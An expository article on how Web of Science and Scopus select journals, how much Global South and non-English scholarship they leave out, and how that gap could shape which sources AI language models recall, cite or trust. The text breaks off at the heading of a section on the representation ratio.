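# How relying on indexed journals builds regional bias into what AI models treat as authoritative

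## Citation indexes, language models and the meaning of "authoritative"

A citation index is a database of scholarly publications that records which works cite which. The two best known, Web of Science and Scopus, each cover more than 20,000 journals and admit them by editorial choice. Both leave out much of the scholarship published outside the rich English-speaking countries or in languages other than English. Many people now put research questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from published scholarship and often search it. The models' answers could therefore leave out the same work that the indexes do. Whether they do depends on several steps between the index and the answer, and on what it means for a model to treat a source as authoritative.

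### What a citation index records

The idea of a citation index came from law. Since 1873 American lawyers have checked whether a precedent still stands by using Shepard's Citations, which lists under each court case the later decisions that refer to it. The American information scientist Eugene Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed a similar tool for research papers, chiefly so that scholars would stop citing work that others had already criticised. To try it out, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a famous earlier paper by Hans Selye on the "general adaptation syndrome". He found 23, none of which the standard medical subject index listed under "Adaptation". A citation index uses the links that authors make themselves, which Garfield likened to having "an army of indexers", whereas a subject index depends on a cataloguer guessing what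 future readers will look for.

*A unique and innovative tool for navigating the research literature*, an explainer from Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, adopts the historian Derek Price's distinction between references and citations. If paper R lists paper C in its bibliography, R contains a *reference* to C, and C has a *citation* from R. Anyone can count a paper's references from its bibliography. Counting its citations requires searching all the papers that might have cited it, so an index's total leaves out citations from journals it doesn't cover.

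A journal is "indexed" when a database holds records of its articles. Each record lists the article's title, authors, affiliations and references, and usually includes the abstract, but it is not the article itself. Borrego and Urbano (2025) explain in *OpenAlex* that Web of Science and Scopus also keep an entry for a work they do not cover if a covered work cites it, but a search will not retrieve that work.

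Garfield's Science Citation Index, the ancestor of Web of Science, appeared in 1963 and covered 613 journals. Someone had to type in every reference by hand, so complete coverage was impossible. Garfield had argued from the start that "lack of complete coverage is not necessarily an argument against a citation index", and even thought it an argument in favour. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, has wider coverage but also chooses its journals. Databases that choose which journals to cover are *selective indexes*.

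An *inclusive index* gathers records automatically, with little editorial selection. Google Scholar, also from 2004, does this by crawling the web. OpenAlex, which the nonprofit OurResearch announced in 2022, draws on open sources such as Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit details of their publications. By November 2025 it held about 271 million works. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) describes it as a response to the biases of the two older databases. Inclusiveness is a matter of degree. *Scilit with the Integrated Impact Indicator Assessment* (2026) ranks Google Scholar and Dimensions, another large database, as more inclusive than Web of Science and Scopus, and OpenAlex as more inclusive than Dimensions. Broader coverage also brings in incomplete and unchecked records. Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of OpenAlex's standard records lacked an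 abstract, and Crossref does not clean or check what publishers send it. An inclusive index can also miss journals whose publishers deposit nothing.

### How "indexed" came to mean "good"

Garfield defended selective indexing in 1971 by arguing that 500 to 1,000 journals would account for 80 to 100% of all journal references (Mills and Asubiaro, 2024, *Does the African academy need its own citation index?*). This gives a librarian on a budget a sensible reason to start with those journals, but it shows only that indexed authors seldom cite the others, not that the others are bad. Garfield's company also published impact factors, which are averages of the citations that a journal's recent articles receive. Having one soon became a sign of a journal's standing, and so did being indexed. When the indexes went digital in the 1990s, ranking companies and governments could use them in bulk.

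Official documents now use the two meanings together. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026) counts the papers each university's scholars publish in Scopus-indexed journals, and describes the count as a sign of the "ability to get papers published in quality peer-reviewed journals". This measure makes up 5.5% of a university's score, and measures of research quality that use Elsevier's citation data make up another 30%.

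Journal indexing also affects academic promotion. In *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) checked rules for promotion to full professor from 121 countries for thirty criteria. Journal indexing appeared in about 43% of policies, after weighting for the number of researchers in each country. According to Mills and Asubiaro, Covenant University in Nigeria requires "international" publications, which it defines as articles in journals from the top quartile of Web of Science and Scopus.

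Research funding can also depend on publishing in indexed journals. *Конкурсная документация на грантовое финансирование* (2025), the Kazakhstan Science Committee's rules for state research grants in 2026–2028, requires the leader of a basic-research project in the natural sciences to have a suitable record since 2020. One way to qualify is to have two papers in journals from the top three quartiles of Web of Science, or from the upper half of Scopus by citation score, plus one in a journal on a national list. Papers in journals that Scopus has discontinued for violations do not count. The rule for leaders of national security projects, who often cannot publish abroad, does not mention either database's journal rankings.

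South Africa recognises a wider range of journals. Its universities earn a subsidy for articles in approved journals, and in April 2026 the Department of Higher Education and Training's *ZAPublication Monitor and the Journal Finder* (2026) announced a master list of more than 49,000 titles. Besides Web of Science and Scopus, the list covers nationally accredited journals, the Directory of Open Access Journals, SciELO's South African collection and a Norwegian register, according to CREST's *ZA Publications Monitor*, the website that hosts it. Even so, a university loses the subsidy for an article if one of the recognised indexes has delisted the journal.

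Rules like these give editors good reason to care about indexing. When Scopus accepted the *Nigerian Journal of Technology* in November 2023, after two earlier applications, its editor announced a "brand new" journal, although its title and subject had not changed.

### Absent, unavailable, unreliable

Whether Scopus lists a journal, whether readers can get hold of it and whether they should trust it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. African Journals Online, a web platform, hosts more than 700 African journals, and anyone with a browser can find them there, although the selective indexes leave out many of them. Conversely, Scopus may list an article that sits behind a subscription few African libraries can afford.

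A journal's index status is some evidence of its quality, but how strong that evidence is must be established separately. Scopus dropped three well-known Nigerian medical journals between 2016 and 2021, although the World Health Organization's African Index Medicus listed all three. Mills and Asubiaro report that the journals had struggled to attract submissions and to publish on time. Those are real failings, but a late issue can still contain a sound clinical trial. Inclusion guarantees little either, since critics have accused both databases of admitting "predatory" journals, which take authors' fees and skimp on review, though some unindexed journals are just as bad.

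Critics charged that Garfield's index discriminated against what people then called Third World journals. In *A Statistically Valid Definition of Bias Is Needed*, Garfield (1997) objected that nobody had an objective definition of bias for such a database. If a country publishes many weak journals, a fair selection will include few of them. He also pointed out that a country's local journals may drop out of the index while its researchers publish more in foreign journals that stay in.

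In *To What Extent is Inclusion in the Web of Science an Indicator*, Chavarro, Ràfols and Tang (2019) offer a way to answer the objection, using a distinction from the sociologist Robert Merton. *Universalistic* criteria, such as peer review, regular publication and scientific impact, can apply to any journal. *Particularistic* criteria concern a journal's country, language or discipline. If two journals match on the universalistic criteria and the index still tends to admit the one from the favoured country, Garfield's defence does not explain the difference.

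*Regional bias* here means a systematic difference in how work is included, found or judged that follows its place or language of publication rather than its quality. A lopsided count of journals is a reason to look for regional bias but does not prove it. The definition leaves open whether an index can fairly use English as a criterion. Garfield thought an international index could, because English had become the common language of science. Even if he was right, the criterion shuts out good work in Portuguese or Indonesian. Tennant (2020), in *Web of Science and Scopus are not global databases of knowledge*, thinks this exclusion is serious enough that funders should build a community-controlled replacement.

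The regions at issue are mostly in the *Global South*, meaning low- and middle-income countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Researchers define the term differently. Lim and colleagues follow a United Nations classification, which puts 89 of their 121 countries in the South. Averages over such a large group can hide big differences between countries. South Africa alone publishes more than half of the sub-Saharan journals in the selective indexes.

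### Where published research enters a model's answer

The earliest point is *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model. Engineers assemble a very large collection of text, and the model predicts it piece by piece. A training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later predictions. Afterwards the model keeps only the parameters, not the collection. *Recall* means answering from those parameters alone, without searching. If an article was missing from the collection, the model can recall its findings only through other texts that reported them.

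When Scopus removes a journal from its lists, the journal's articles stay on the web, where developers may still collect them. Selective indexes therefore affect pretraining directly only if developers use them to filter the text. Indexes may also have an indirect effect. Authors under pressure to publish in indexed journals also tend to cite them, as Mills and Asubiaro note, so other texts probably discuss those journals more.

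*Retrieval* happens later, when somebody asks a question. Software turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a database, and adds passages from them to the model's input for it to use in writing its answer. Booth, in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, gives a common definition of the technique, in which the model consults "an authoritative knowledge base outside of its training data sources". The definition does not specify who decides that the knowledge base is authoritative. The knowledge base also need not be a selective index. Several AI research tools use inclusive databases such as OpenAlex, which may well contain journals that Web of Science rejects.

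The model may also receive a *source label* (the name of a journal, institution, country or news outlet) with a passage. The label is just more text in the model's input, but it can change how the model uses the passage. This could happen even when the search results include every relevant article, so better coverage alone would not remove this kind of bias.

### What it means for a model to treat a source as authoritative

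One could ask a model which journals it trusts. The reply would be a piece of writing about trust, and might not match the way the model handles journals when it is answering some other question. A behavioural definition is safer. Suppose a nurse in Ghana asks how common a certain infection is in local hospitals, and a Ghanaian journal and a British one have published different figures. The model treats the British journal as more authoritative to the extent that it does any of the following:

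- it recalls the British study without searching, and not the Ghanaian one;
- it cites the British study in its answer;
- it ranks the British study higher when it sorts what a search has returned;
- it gives the British figure when it has both studies in front of it.

The last case is a *knowledge conflict*, in which two documents given to a model disagree about a fact. Saying that the model "believes" one of them means only that its answer follows that document. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the British study may have the larger sample, and then a careful human reader would prefer it too. The preference would show regional bias if it persisted between studies of equal quality, or if swapping the journals' names reversed it.

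The behaviours can come apart. A model might cite the Ghanaian article because it was free to read, and still repeat the British number.

### The chain from index to answer

The claim that selective indexing builds regional bias into AI models is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. Web of Science and Scopus select journals partly by place and language, over and above quality.
2. The journals left out contain a good deal of sound scholarship, and some regions lose far more of it than others.
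3. The omission carries over into the text that developers train on, the databases that AI tools search, or the labels that accompany what the tools find.
4. Models then recall, cite, rank or believe work from the favoured regions more than comparable work from elsewhere.
5. The answers come out different, and worse, than they would have been with the missing work.

Each link needs its own evidence. A regional imbalance in the journals missing from an index is not evidence of what a developer put into a training collection. A chatbot may cite mostly American papers largely because English dominates the web and famous papers attract attention wherever they appear, with indexing playing little part. To show that indexing causes the preference, a researcher would have to compare papers that are similar in language, citations and availability but differ in whether a selective index covers them.

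The last link can fail even if all the others hold. A model that never cites a Ghanaian journal may still give the nurse the right figure if someone reported it in a journal the model does use. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest for facts that appear only in the local literature, such as how a disease behaves in one district or whether a crop variety survives there.

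## How Web of Science and Scopus choose journals

The case for covering only some journals is that a few journals receive most citations. In the 1930s, the British librarian Samuel Bradford had noticed that articles on a subject are concentrated in a handful of journals, with the rest scattered across many others. In *Citation Analysis as a Tool in Journal Evaluation* (1972), Garfield tested whether the same held for science as a whole. He examined about a million references printed in the last quarter of 1969 by the 2,200 journals then in his index. They cited some 12,000 journals, but 152 of these received half of all the references to journals. He concluded that a good general science collection needed no more than a few hundred titles.

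In *The Significant Scientific Literature Appears In A Small Core Of Journals*, Garfield (1996) found that 500 of the 3,400 journals in the 1994 index published about half of the articles, and that 500, not necessarily the same ones, accounted for more than 70% of what was cited. With 2,000 journals, the shares rose to about 85% and 95%. The 1987 figures were almost identical. He argued that the number of journals in the world was therefore "irrelevant".

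All these figures come from the reference lists of journals already in the index. Garfield recognized in 1972 that journals outside the index might cite themselves and one another so often that including them would change the rankings. He thought this was most likely for journals that do not use the Roman alphabet. A complete count would probably still find a small core, though it might contain different journals.

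The fact that a few journals collect most citations also gives no reason to prefer one small journal to another. Garfield wrote in 1997 that disputes about bias concern the thousands of small journals that remain once the core is included. Both indexes now extend far beyond any core of a few hundred journals.

### The first list and Africa's absence from it

Garfield recalled in *The Use of Journal Impact Factors and Citation Analysis* that his staff chose the first journals in 1961 through "quick decisions". They drew on his company's experience with *Current Contents*, a booklet that reprinted journals' contents pages for American librarians and researchers. Mills and Asubiaro sorted the 613 journals in the 1963 index by country. The United States and Britain published 70% of them, and the rest of Europe published nearly all the others. Ten came from Russia, seven from Japan, four from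 Latin America, three from India and two from China. None came from Africa, although one later estimate put the number of African journals in the early 1960s at 550 to 650.

The Social Science Citation Index followed in 1973 with 1,000 journals, again none of them African. Coverage of the rest of the Global South stayed thin and sometimes shrank. Mills and Asubiaro cite a 1995 *Scientific American* analysis, which found that the share of indexed journals from what it called the Third World had fallen from about 2.5% to 1.5% in a decade.

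Garfield replied that these countries' scientists were moving to foreign journals, and the number of articles by Mexican authors in the index did rise from 904 in 1981 to 2,478 in 1994. That increase rebuts the charge that the index ignored Mexican scientists, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about Mexican journals, which had lost some of their best authors to the journals the index covered.

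### Submission and review

The two companies organise the decision differently. Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* gives the work to salaried editors, each responsible for particular subjects and with no ties to publishers or research institutes. Only a journal's publisher can submit it. The editors then apply up to 28 criteria in stages:

1. *Initial triage* establishes that the journal is what it claims to be. It needs a registered serial number (ISSN), a publisher with a physical address, a statement on peer review, named contacts and full access for the editors. A journal that fails can try again at once.
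2. *Editorial triage* covers language, script, publishing schedule, website, ethics policy and the identities of editors and authors. A second failure in a row brings a one-year ban on resubmission.
3. *Quality evaluation* looks at the articles themselves, and at whether the editors and authors have suitable records for the journal's subject. Failure here means waiting at least two years.
4. *Impact evaluation* consists of four further criteria, based mainly on citations.

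A journal that passes the first three stages, which contain 24 criteria, enters the Emerging Sources Citation Index (ESCI). If it also passes the fourth, it can enter the three "flagship" indexes, which cover science, social science, and arts and humanities.

For Scopus, academics recommend which journals to include. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* sets five technical requirements: a described peer-review process, regular publication with an ISSN, a publishing history, English titles and abstracts, and a public ethics statement. Journals that meet them go to the Content Selection and Advisory Board, which assesses editorial policy, content, standing, regularity and online availability. Elsevier's *Scopus Content* reports that 33% of suggested titles, or roughly 1,200 a year, meet the technical requirements. The board accepts half of those, so about one suggestion in six succeeds.

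*Scopus Content Selection and Advisory Board* lists the board's 17 subject chairs and their universities. Eight chairs work in Europe, four of them in Britain. Two work in Hong Kong, and one each in Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan, India, Peru and South Africa. Local boards in China, Thailand, Russia and South Korea also screen their countries' journals, advise editors on the criteria and send recommendations to the main board. One of their stated aims is to improve the acceptance rate of local titles. No African or Latin American country has such a board, so editors in countries such as Nigeria and Brazil don't get this help.

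Elsevier also publishes journals that compete for places in Scopus. Its titles made up 9% of the database in one edition of the *Scopus Content Coverage Guide*, the same share as Springer Nature's. Scopus board members take no part in decisions where they have a conflict of interest, and Clarivate presents its use of in-house editors as a safeguard against such conflicts. Neither arrangement addresses regional bias, because an impartial editor can still introduce it by applying a rule that favors some regions.

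### How each criterion can tilt

The rules most likely to affect regions differently are these, as they stand in the two companies' current policies:

| Criterion | Web of Science | Scopus |
|---|---|---|
| English | Titles and abstracts; the full text may be in any language | Titles, abstracts and the journal's home page |
| Script | References, names and affiliations in Roman script | No rule listed |
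| Schedule | The journal must keep to its stated schedule, which may be irregular or continuous | No delays or interruptions |
| Editors and authors | Geographic spread that fits the journal's scope | Broad geographic spread |
| Citations | Required for the flagship indexes only | Citations within Scopus count towards admission |
| Online presence | Accurate, easily navigated website | Full content online and a good home page |

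**English.** The requirement for English abstracts helps readers find articles, since someone searching in English can find an Indonesian article only if its title or abstract is in English. But it means that Portuguese and Indonesian journals must translate every abstract well enough to satisfy a foreign reader, which English-language journals don't have to do. Language explains much less about why African journals are missing from the indexes. Mills and Asubiaro report that about 97.5% of the African journals in Ulrichsweb, a large commercial directory, publish in English. Ulrichsweb may miss some French and Arabic titles, but most of the African journals known to be missing from the indexes must have failed, or never applied, for some other reason.

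To count a citation, an index has to match a reference to the right journal and article. This was already hard within one alphabet. Garfield's 1969 sample contained more than 100,000 abbreviations for its 12,000 journals, and "Ann. Phys." could mean a German, an English-language or a French journal. Arabic and Chinese references are harder still because one name may have several Roman spellings. Clarivate leaves the conversion to Roman script to the journal, so a Thai editor has to convert reference lists, while a Spanish editor gets them from authors in usable form.

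Web of Science's owners have acknowledged that their selection may be biased against non-Latin alphabets, according to *Journal Maps on the Basis of Scopus Data* (Leydesdorff, de Moya-Anegón and Guerrero-Bote, 2009). In 2007, its science and social science indexes covered 17 of the more than 4,000 journals published in Chinese. Two years later, Scopus listed 323 Chinese-language journals. Scopus was a little over twice the size of those two indexes combined, so size alone does not explain so large a gap. Such a bias may have contributed, but the databases also differed in other ways, including the older collections that Elsevier had brought into Scopus.

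**Regular publication.** A journal that often misses its publication dates may be short of good submissions or close to collapse, but publishing on time also depends on money. A large publisher can pay staff to keep issues on schedule, while many journals of African medical associations depend on unpaid editors and reviewers. The *West African Journal of Medicine*, one of the three Nigerian titles that Scopus dropped, stopped publishing for seven years before its revival in 2021. Clarivate's version of the rule is more lenient because a small journal may declare an irregular schedule and keep to it, but the journal must still publish enough articles to show "sufficient interest" from scholars in the field.

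**International editors and authors.** Editors and authors from many places are a sign that a journal serves more than one department. But a journal of Kenyan land law will draw most of its authors from Kenya, and its editor may have no budget for building a network abroad. Clarivate asks whether the spread fits the journal's scope, so a journal that describes itself as national can still meet the criterion. Scopus assesses "broad geographical distribution" without that qualification. The easiest way to satisfy it is to add foreign names to the editorial board, which doesn't necessarily improve the articles.

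**Technical standards.** None of the online requirements mentions a region, and free publishing software has made many of them easier to meet. A journal still needs someone with the time to maintain a website, document policies and correct records. The *Nigerian Journal of Technology* upgraded its website before Scopus accepted the journal. Elsevier sells universities advice on preparing journals for indexing, which helps the universities that can afford it.

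### Citations that the index cannot count

An index's earlier choices affect its later ones when it judges journals by citations, because it counts only citations from journals it already covers. Two hypothetical journals, one in Surabaya and one in Leeds, are each cited 60 times a year. The Surabaya journal receives 10 of its citations from indexed journals and 50 from Indonesian journals outside the index, while the Leeds journal receives 50 from indexed journals and 10 from others. An editor consulting the index sees 10 citations for Surabaya and 50 for Leeds, and admits the Leeds journal. The index then counts that journal's own references, which raises the citation totals of the mostly British journals it cites. If the index had started with Indonesian journals, the same rule would have favoured the Surabaya journal.

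In *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied 25,671 active journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. The selective indexes cover few of these journals. For one highly cited article in each of three languages, the researchers checked roughly the first hundred citing works in Google Scholar. Journals using the program published 73% of the citing works for an Indonesian article on teaching materials and 78% for a Portuguese one, but only 5% for an English article about statistical software. Three articles are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that work can be heavily cited in its own language and receive most of those citations from the kind of journal that the selective indexes seldom cover.

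Garfield answered, correctly, that exclusion does not stop a journal from being cited. He said that thousands of titles had won admission partly because authors in covered journals had noticed them. But this route depends on the attention of scholars who already publish in covered journals. A journal on a crop disease found in two Ghanaian districts may be essential to local agronomists without ever attracting that attention.

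Clarivate adds to the feedback from citation counts by expecting most authors and most board members of journals in its flagship indexes to have a "discernible publication history in the Web of Science". A scholar who has published for thirty years only in unindexed Brazilian journals has no such history. The remaining impact criterion, the significance of the content, can help regional journals, since editors may count a journal's regional focus in its favour.

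Garfield called the problem a "chicken and egg situation" because indexing every journal would make it easy to see which deserved priority, but no company could afford to include them all. He wanted scientists in each region to send the index ranked lists of their journals, compiling local citation indexes if necessary, as African scholars later tried to do. He also urged poorer countries to merge their "marginal" journals into larger regional ones. That might produce stronger applicants, but it leaves the people most harmed by the index's omissions to correct them.

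### The Emerging Sources Citation Index and the regional databases

ESCI makes entry to Web of Science less dependent on citations. Treadway (2024), the executive editor of Web of Science, described entry to ESCI as "selective but not competitive", because a journal must meet the 24 quality criteria but does not have to outperform its rivals in citations. Clarivate now assesses every new submission this way and puts the successful ones in ESCI. Testa (2009), in *The Thomson Reuters Journal Selection Process*, describes how Clarivate's predecessors examined the citation record of a journal or its contributors as part of selection in the early 2000s. Web of Science is now more open on this point than Scopus, whose board still considers how often Scopus-covered articles cite the applicant.

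Publishers cannot apply to have a journal promoted out of ESCI. Once a year, Clarivate uses new citation data to pick a "small cohort" of high-ranking journals to assess against the impact criteria. Meanwhile, ESCI journals receive impact factors and, in science and social science, appear in the same rankings as flagship titles. These rankings can matter to an author as much as admission, because rules like Kazakhstan's depend on a journal's quartile. An ESCI journal with few visible citations may be indexed and still not count under them.

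Web of Science has also extended its regional coverage. In 2008 its then owner announced 700 additional "regional" journals in the core product. Leydesdorff and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that the effect was marked for Eastern Europe and smaller for other parts of the world. The Web of Science platform also hosts separate regional databases, including the SciELO Citation Index, which is built on a network of open access journals that began in Brazil, and databases for Chinese, Korean and Arabic-language research. Subscribers can search these databases, but being listed in one does not put a journal in the Core Collection, and only Core Collection journals are eligible for an impact factor. A researcher or software developer who takes "Web of Science" to mean only the Core Collection will miss the regional databases.

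### Removal

Admission is provisional in both databases. Clarivate re-evaluates journals periodically, moves flagship titles down to ESCI if their citations decline, and removes any journal that no longer meets the quality criteria. Its terms also allow it to delete articles it has already indexed.

Scopus re-evaluates a journal after complaints about its publishing standards, or when a statistical model flags unusual patterns in its output, citations, co-authorship or content. It stops adding the journal's new articles while the board decides. If the board drops the journal, its older articles normally stay in the database. A publisher can appeal a rejection within six weeks, but only by showing significant factual errors in the review.

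Mills and Asubiaro count 536 journals that Scopus removed between 2016 and 2020. They describe benchmarks under which a journal could be flagged if its self-citation rate was more than twice the average for its field, or if its citations, article count or clicks on Scopus fell below half the average. A small journal serving a specialised local community could fail all of these benchmarks without any misconduct. Elsevier's current policy no longer lists numerical thresholds, and the company does not publish the settings of the model it uses to flag journals, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it still flags small regional ones.

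### Keeping out deceptive journals

The companies defend selection mainly by arguing that without it, their databases would fill with journals that fake peer review or exist to collect fees. Clarivate says it now concentrates on quality checks to keep Web of Science free of "compromised content". The danger is real, and several of the checks can expose fraud, such as verifying that board members exist or reading articles for signs of missing review.

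This could explain much of the exclusion only if such journals are common among those left out. Khanna and colleagues compared the journals they studied, about 80% of them in the Global South, with two well-known lists of suspected predatory publishing. Cabells Predatory Reports, a subscription service, contained 237 of them (1.0%), and the list that the American librarian Jeffrey Beall kept until 2017 contained 366 (1.4%). Since 82 journals were on both lists, 521 were on at least one, or about 2% of the total. Khanna and Willinsky later examined these 521 journals in *What Those Responsible for Open Infrastructure in Scholarly Communication Can Do*.

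This figure is a minimum, because compilers of such lists can only include journals they have noticed, and nearly half of this sample is Indonesian. The researchers also disclose that they belong to the project that develops the publishing software. But the defence would hold only if the lists were very incomplete. Even if they had missed nine out of every ten deceptive journals, about four-fifths of the sample would still be honest. There is also a financial reason to expect a low rate. An earlier survey suggested that some 84% of journals using the software are *diamond journals*, which charge neither readers nor authors and so have little to gain from accepting bad papers.

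Clarivate and Elsevier may reject an honest journal because it is weak, and many of the 25,671 journals may never have applied. Still, there is some evidence of quality, because the Directory of Open Access Journals listed 5,312 of them, more than three times as many as Scopus. The directory reviews applicants against scholarly standards but has no citation test.

Selection also encourages some of the abuse it is meant to prevent. Universities reward publication in indexed journals, so those journals receive more submissions, and publishers that charge authors earn more by accepting more papers. Mills and Asubiaro describe indexed journals that lowered their reviewing standards or lost control of special issues to outsiders. Screening for such conduct is worthwhile in every country, but it does not require references in Roman script or citations from journals that are already indexed.

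## How much scholarship the selective indexes leave out

Nobody has a complete list of the world's scholarly journals, so researchers estimate what the selective indexes leave out by taking another list as a benchmark and counting how many of its journals also appear in Web of Science or Scopus. The results vary widely with the kind of journal counted. In a vetted directory, 77% of the fee-charging medical journals appear in at least one of the two indexes, whereas Web of Science covers about 1% of the journals that run on a popular free publishing program.

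### Open access journals that have passed a review

The Directory of Open Access Journals is a useful benchmark because it reviews its applicants, so a journal it lists may be weak but is unlikely to be fake. Simard, Basson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Geographic and Linguistic Coverage of Gold and Diamond Open Access*, looked for the directory's journals in OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. Their preprint, *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024), describes the method. They downloaded the directory's records in February 2024 and matched journals by serial number and title, checking publishers and cities by hand because different journals sometimes share a name. They then separated diamond journals from *gold journals*, open access journals that charge authors a fee.

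According to the preprint, 60% of the diamond journals were in neither selective index, compared with about a third of the gold ones. The share that at least one of the two indexes covered depended heavily on the field:

| Field | Gold journals | Diamond journals |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 77% | 47% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 68% | 45% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 30% | 32% |

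The gold figures come from the preprint. The diamond figures also appear in the published article, according to Taubert's (2025) review of work on diamond journals, *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy*.

In medicine and science, journals that charge authors are much more likely to be in the indexes. In the social sciences and humanities, a fee makes almost no difference, largely because of Indonesia, which publishes more than a third of the gold journals in those fields. Nearly all of its journals are missing from both indexes. Britain, the United States and China publish nearly two-thirds of the gold medical journals, and nearly all of those are in the indexes.

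By contrast, Latin America and the Caribbean publishes less than 2.5% of the directory's gold journals but nearly a quarter of its diamond ones, second only to Europe and Central Asia. Most of the region's journals are in neither index. Simard and colleagues also found that in every income group below the richest, fewer than half of the diamond journals were in either index. Taubert notes that in the published version, this share falls as national income falls in all three fields.

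This is better evidence of regional bias than a raw count of journals, because the journals being compared charge no fees, belong to the same broad field and have passed the same review. It does not prove bias, because the directory's review sets only a minimum standard. Journals that meet it may still differ considerably in editing, article quality and how regularly they publish, and the researchers did not measure these differences.

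Coverage also varies by language. The preprint reports that about 30% of the journals publishing in languages other than English were in at least one of the selective indexes, compared with a much higher share of English-only journals. More than three-quarters of gold journals in medicine and science accept only English, so few of them are at a disadvantage. Among diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities, 27% accept no English and another 49% accept English alongside some other language.

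Mongeon and Paul-Hus (2016), whose work Simard and colleagues summarise, had earlier compared both indexes with Ulrich's directory of periodicals, the source of Ulrichsweb. They found that both indexes overrepresented English-language journals and journals in natural science, engineering and medicine relative to the directory, and underrepresented journals in the social sciences and humanities.

Measuring the indexes against the Directory of Open Access Journals probably makes them look more complete than they are. Journals have to apply to join the directory, and many small ones never do. Estimates of the number of diamond journals worldwide range from 17,000 to 29,000, and perhaps a third of them are in the directory. In Canada, 29% are. If journals outside the directory are also less likely to be in Scopus, the share of diamond journals missing from Scopus is above 60%.

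### National lists from seven countries

One way to avoid this problem is to start from each country's own records. In *Beyond the oligopoly*, Kulczycki, Alonso Gamboa and colleagues did this for Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Finland, Mexico, Poland and Turkey, where they work. They combined international serial-number records with seven other sources as of March 2024, then checked the result against national information where it existed. For Poland, they used a national database of scholarly journals. Argentina's national registry was so out of date that they used a survey of active journals instead.

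They ended up with 15,053 journals. Web of Science covered 8.5% of them, Scopus 10.2% and OpenAlex 51.2%. Most of the Web of Science journals were in ESCI, its list of emerging sources, so the table separates that list from the flagship indexes:

| Country | Journals | Web of Science flagship indexes | ESCI | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1,253 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 44.4% |
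| Brazil | 5,640 | 1.8% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 53.2% |
| Colombia | 428 | 2.8% | 25.9% | 26.9% | 91.1% |
| Finland | 387 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 9.8% | 24.0% |
| Mexico | 777 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 12.7% | 58.3% |
| Poland | 3,134 | 4.9% | 6.5% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| Turkey | 3,434 | 1.4% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 48.8% |

Finland is one of the richest countries in the world, but Web of Science includes under 5% of its journals, the lowest share among the seven countries. Finland also has the lowest share in OpenAlex. Learned societies publish 62% of Finnish journals and commercial companies publish hardly any, which may matter more here than national wealth. Across the seven countries, commercial publishers' journals were among the most likely to be in the databases, while the selective indexes often covered less than 10% of journals from independent editors and government bodies. The researchers had no consistent data on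 language, so they could not tell how much of the Finnish gap reflects publishing in Finnish or Swedish.

Colombia's score is high partly because its list includes only journals in Publindex, the official national database, and Colombian science policy encourages those journals to seek places in Web of Science and Scopus. Publindex's selection also keeps the list short. Brazil's list is thirteen times as long and includes many journals that a Brazilian equivalent of Publindex might have left out. A Colombian journal therefore does not necessarily have four times a Brazilian journal's chance of being indexed.

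The gap may also be somewhat smaller than these figures indicate. Kulczycki and colleagues treated a journal as active if the records gave a starting year and no closing date, but small journals often stop publishing without telling the registry. Even if a third of the 15,053 journals had closed, and none of those was in Scopus, Scopus would still cover only about 15% of the rest.

### African journals

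In *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus*, Amboka, Sindi and colleagues (2025) looked for 1,116 journals hosted by African institutions in the two indexes. They took the journals from African Journals Online and Sabinet, two platforms that host African titles. In the spring of 2023, they found about 17% of the journals in Scopus (11.8% in both indexes and 5.1% in Scopus only) and about 63% in neither index.

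The researchers searched for each journal's name in Google Scholar Metrics, which lists journals' citation scores. A journal can be missing from that listing while its articles still appear in an ordinary Google Scholar search, so a reader searching by topic could find some of the 63%. A smaller problem with the Scopus figure is that the sample includes journals that may no longer publish.

The 17% share is higher than Scopus's coverage of Brazil or Turkey, but it does not show that African journals fare better, because these platforms host only journals that have already met some conditions. The Brazilian list came from much broader records. Comparing continents requires the same kind of list for each, and Ulrichsweb covers the whole world. Among the journals it lists, a sub-Saharan journal is about a quarter as likely as a European one to be in the selective indexes.

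### Journals that use free publishing software

Khanna and colleagues studied 25,671 journals that use Open Journal Systems and found the lowest coverage of all, with only 1.2% of the journals in Web of Science and 5.7% in Scopus. According to Simard and colleagues, the inclusive indexes covered far more of these journals, with 54.3% in Dimensions, 63.8% in OpenAlex and 88.3% in Google Scholar. Later accounts give slightly different figures for Scopus. Taubert gives 3.9%, and a follow-up by two members of the original team gives 7%. By all three figures, Scopus left out more than 90% of the journals.

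These percentages don't apply to scholarly publishing as a whole. The biggest commercial publishers, whose journals fill much of Web of Science and Scopus, mostly have their own systems, so the sample leaves out many of the journals most likely to be indexed. The sample also counts a journal as active if it published just five items in a year. Still, it shows that many working journals exist almost entirely outside the selective indexes. About 24,000 of the journals in the sample were missing from Scopus.

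In the follow-up, *On the Open Road to Universal Indexing*, Chavarro, Alperin and Willinsky (2025) found 47,625 active journals using the software. These journals published nearly three million items between 2020 and 2023. OpenAlex included at least one article from 71% of the journals. The share was close to 70% for both rich and middle-income countries, but only 47% for low-income countries. It was 74% for journals that publish almost entirely in English, 64% for those that use a single other language, and 55% for those that use several languages other than English.

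An inclusive index can thus reproduce some of the pattern found in the selective ones, even though no editor chooses among journals, because registering articles with Crossref takes money and staff time. However, the figure for low-income countries is based on only 165 of the 47,625 journals. Journals from these countries are scarce in any database mostly because the countries can support so few to begin with.

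### The representation ratio

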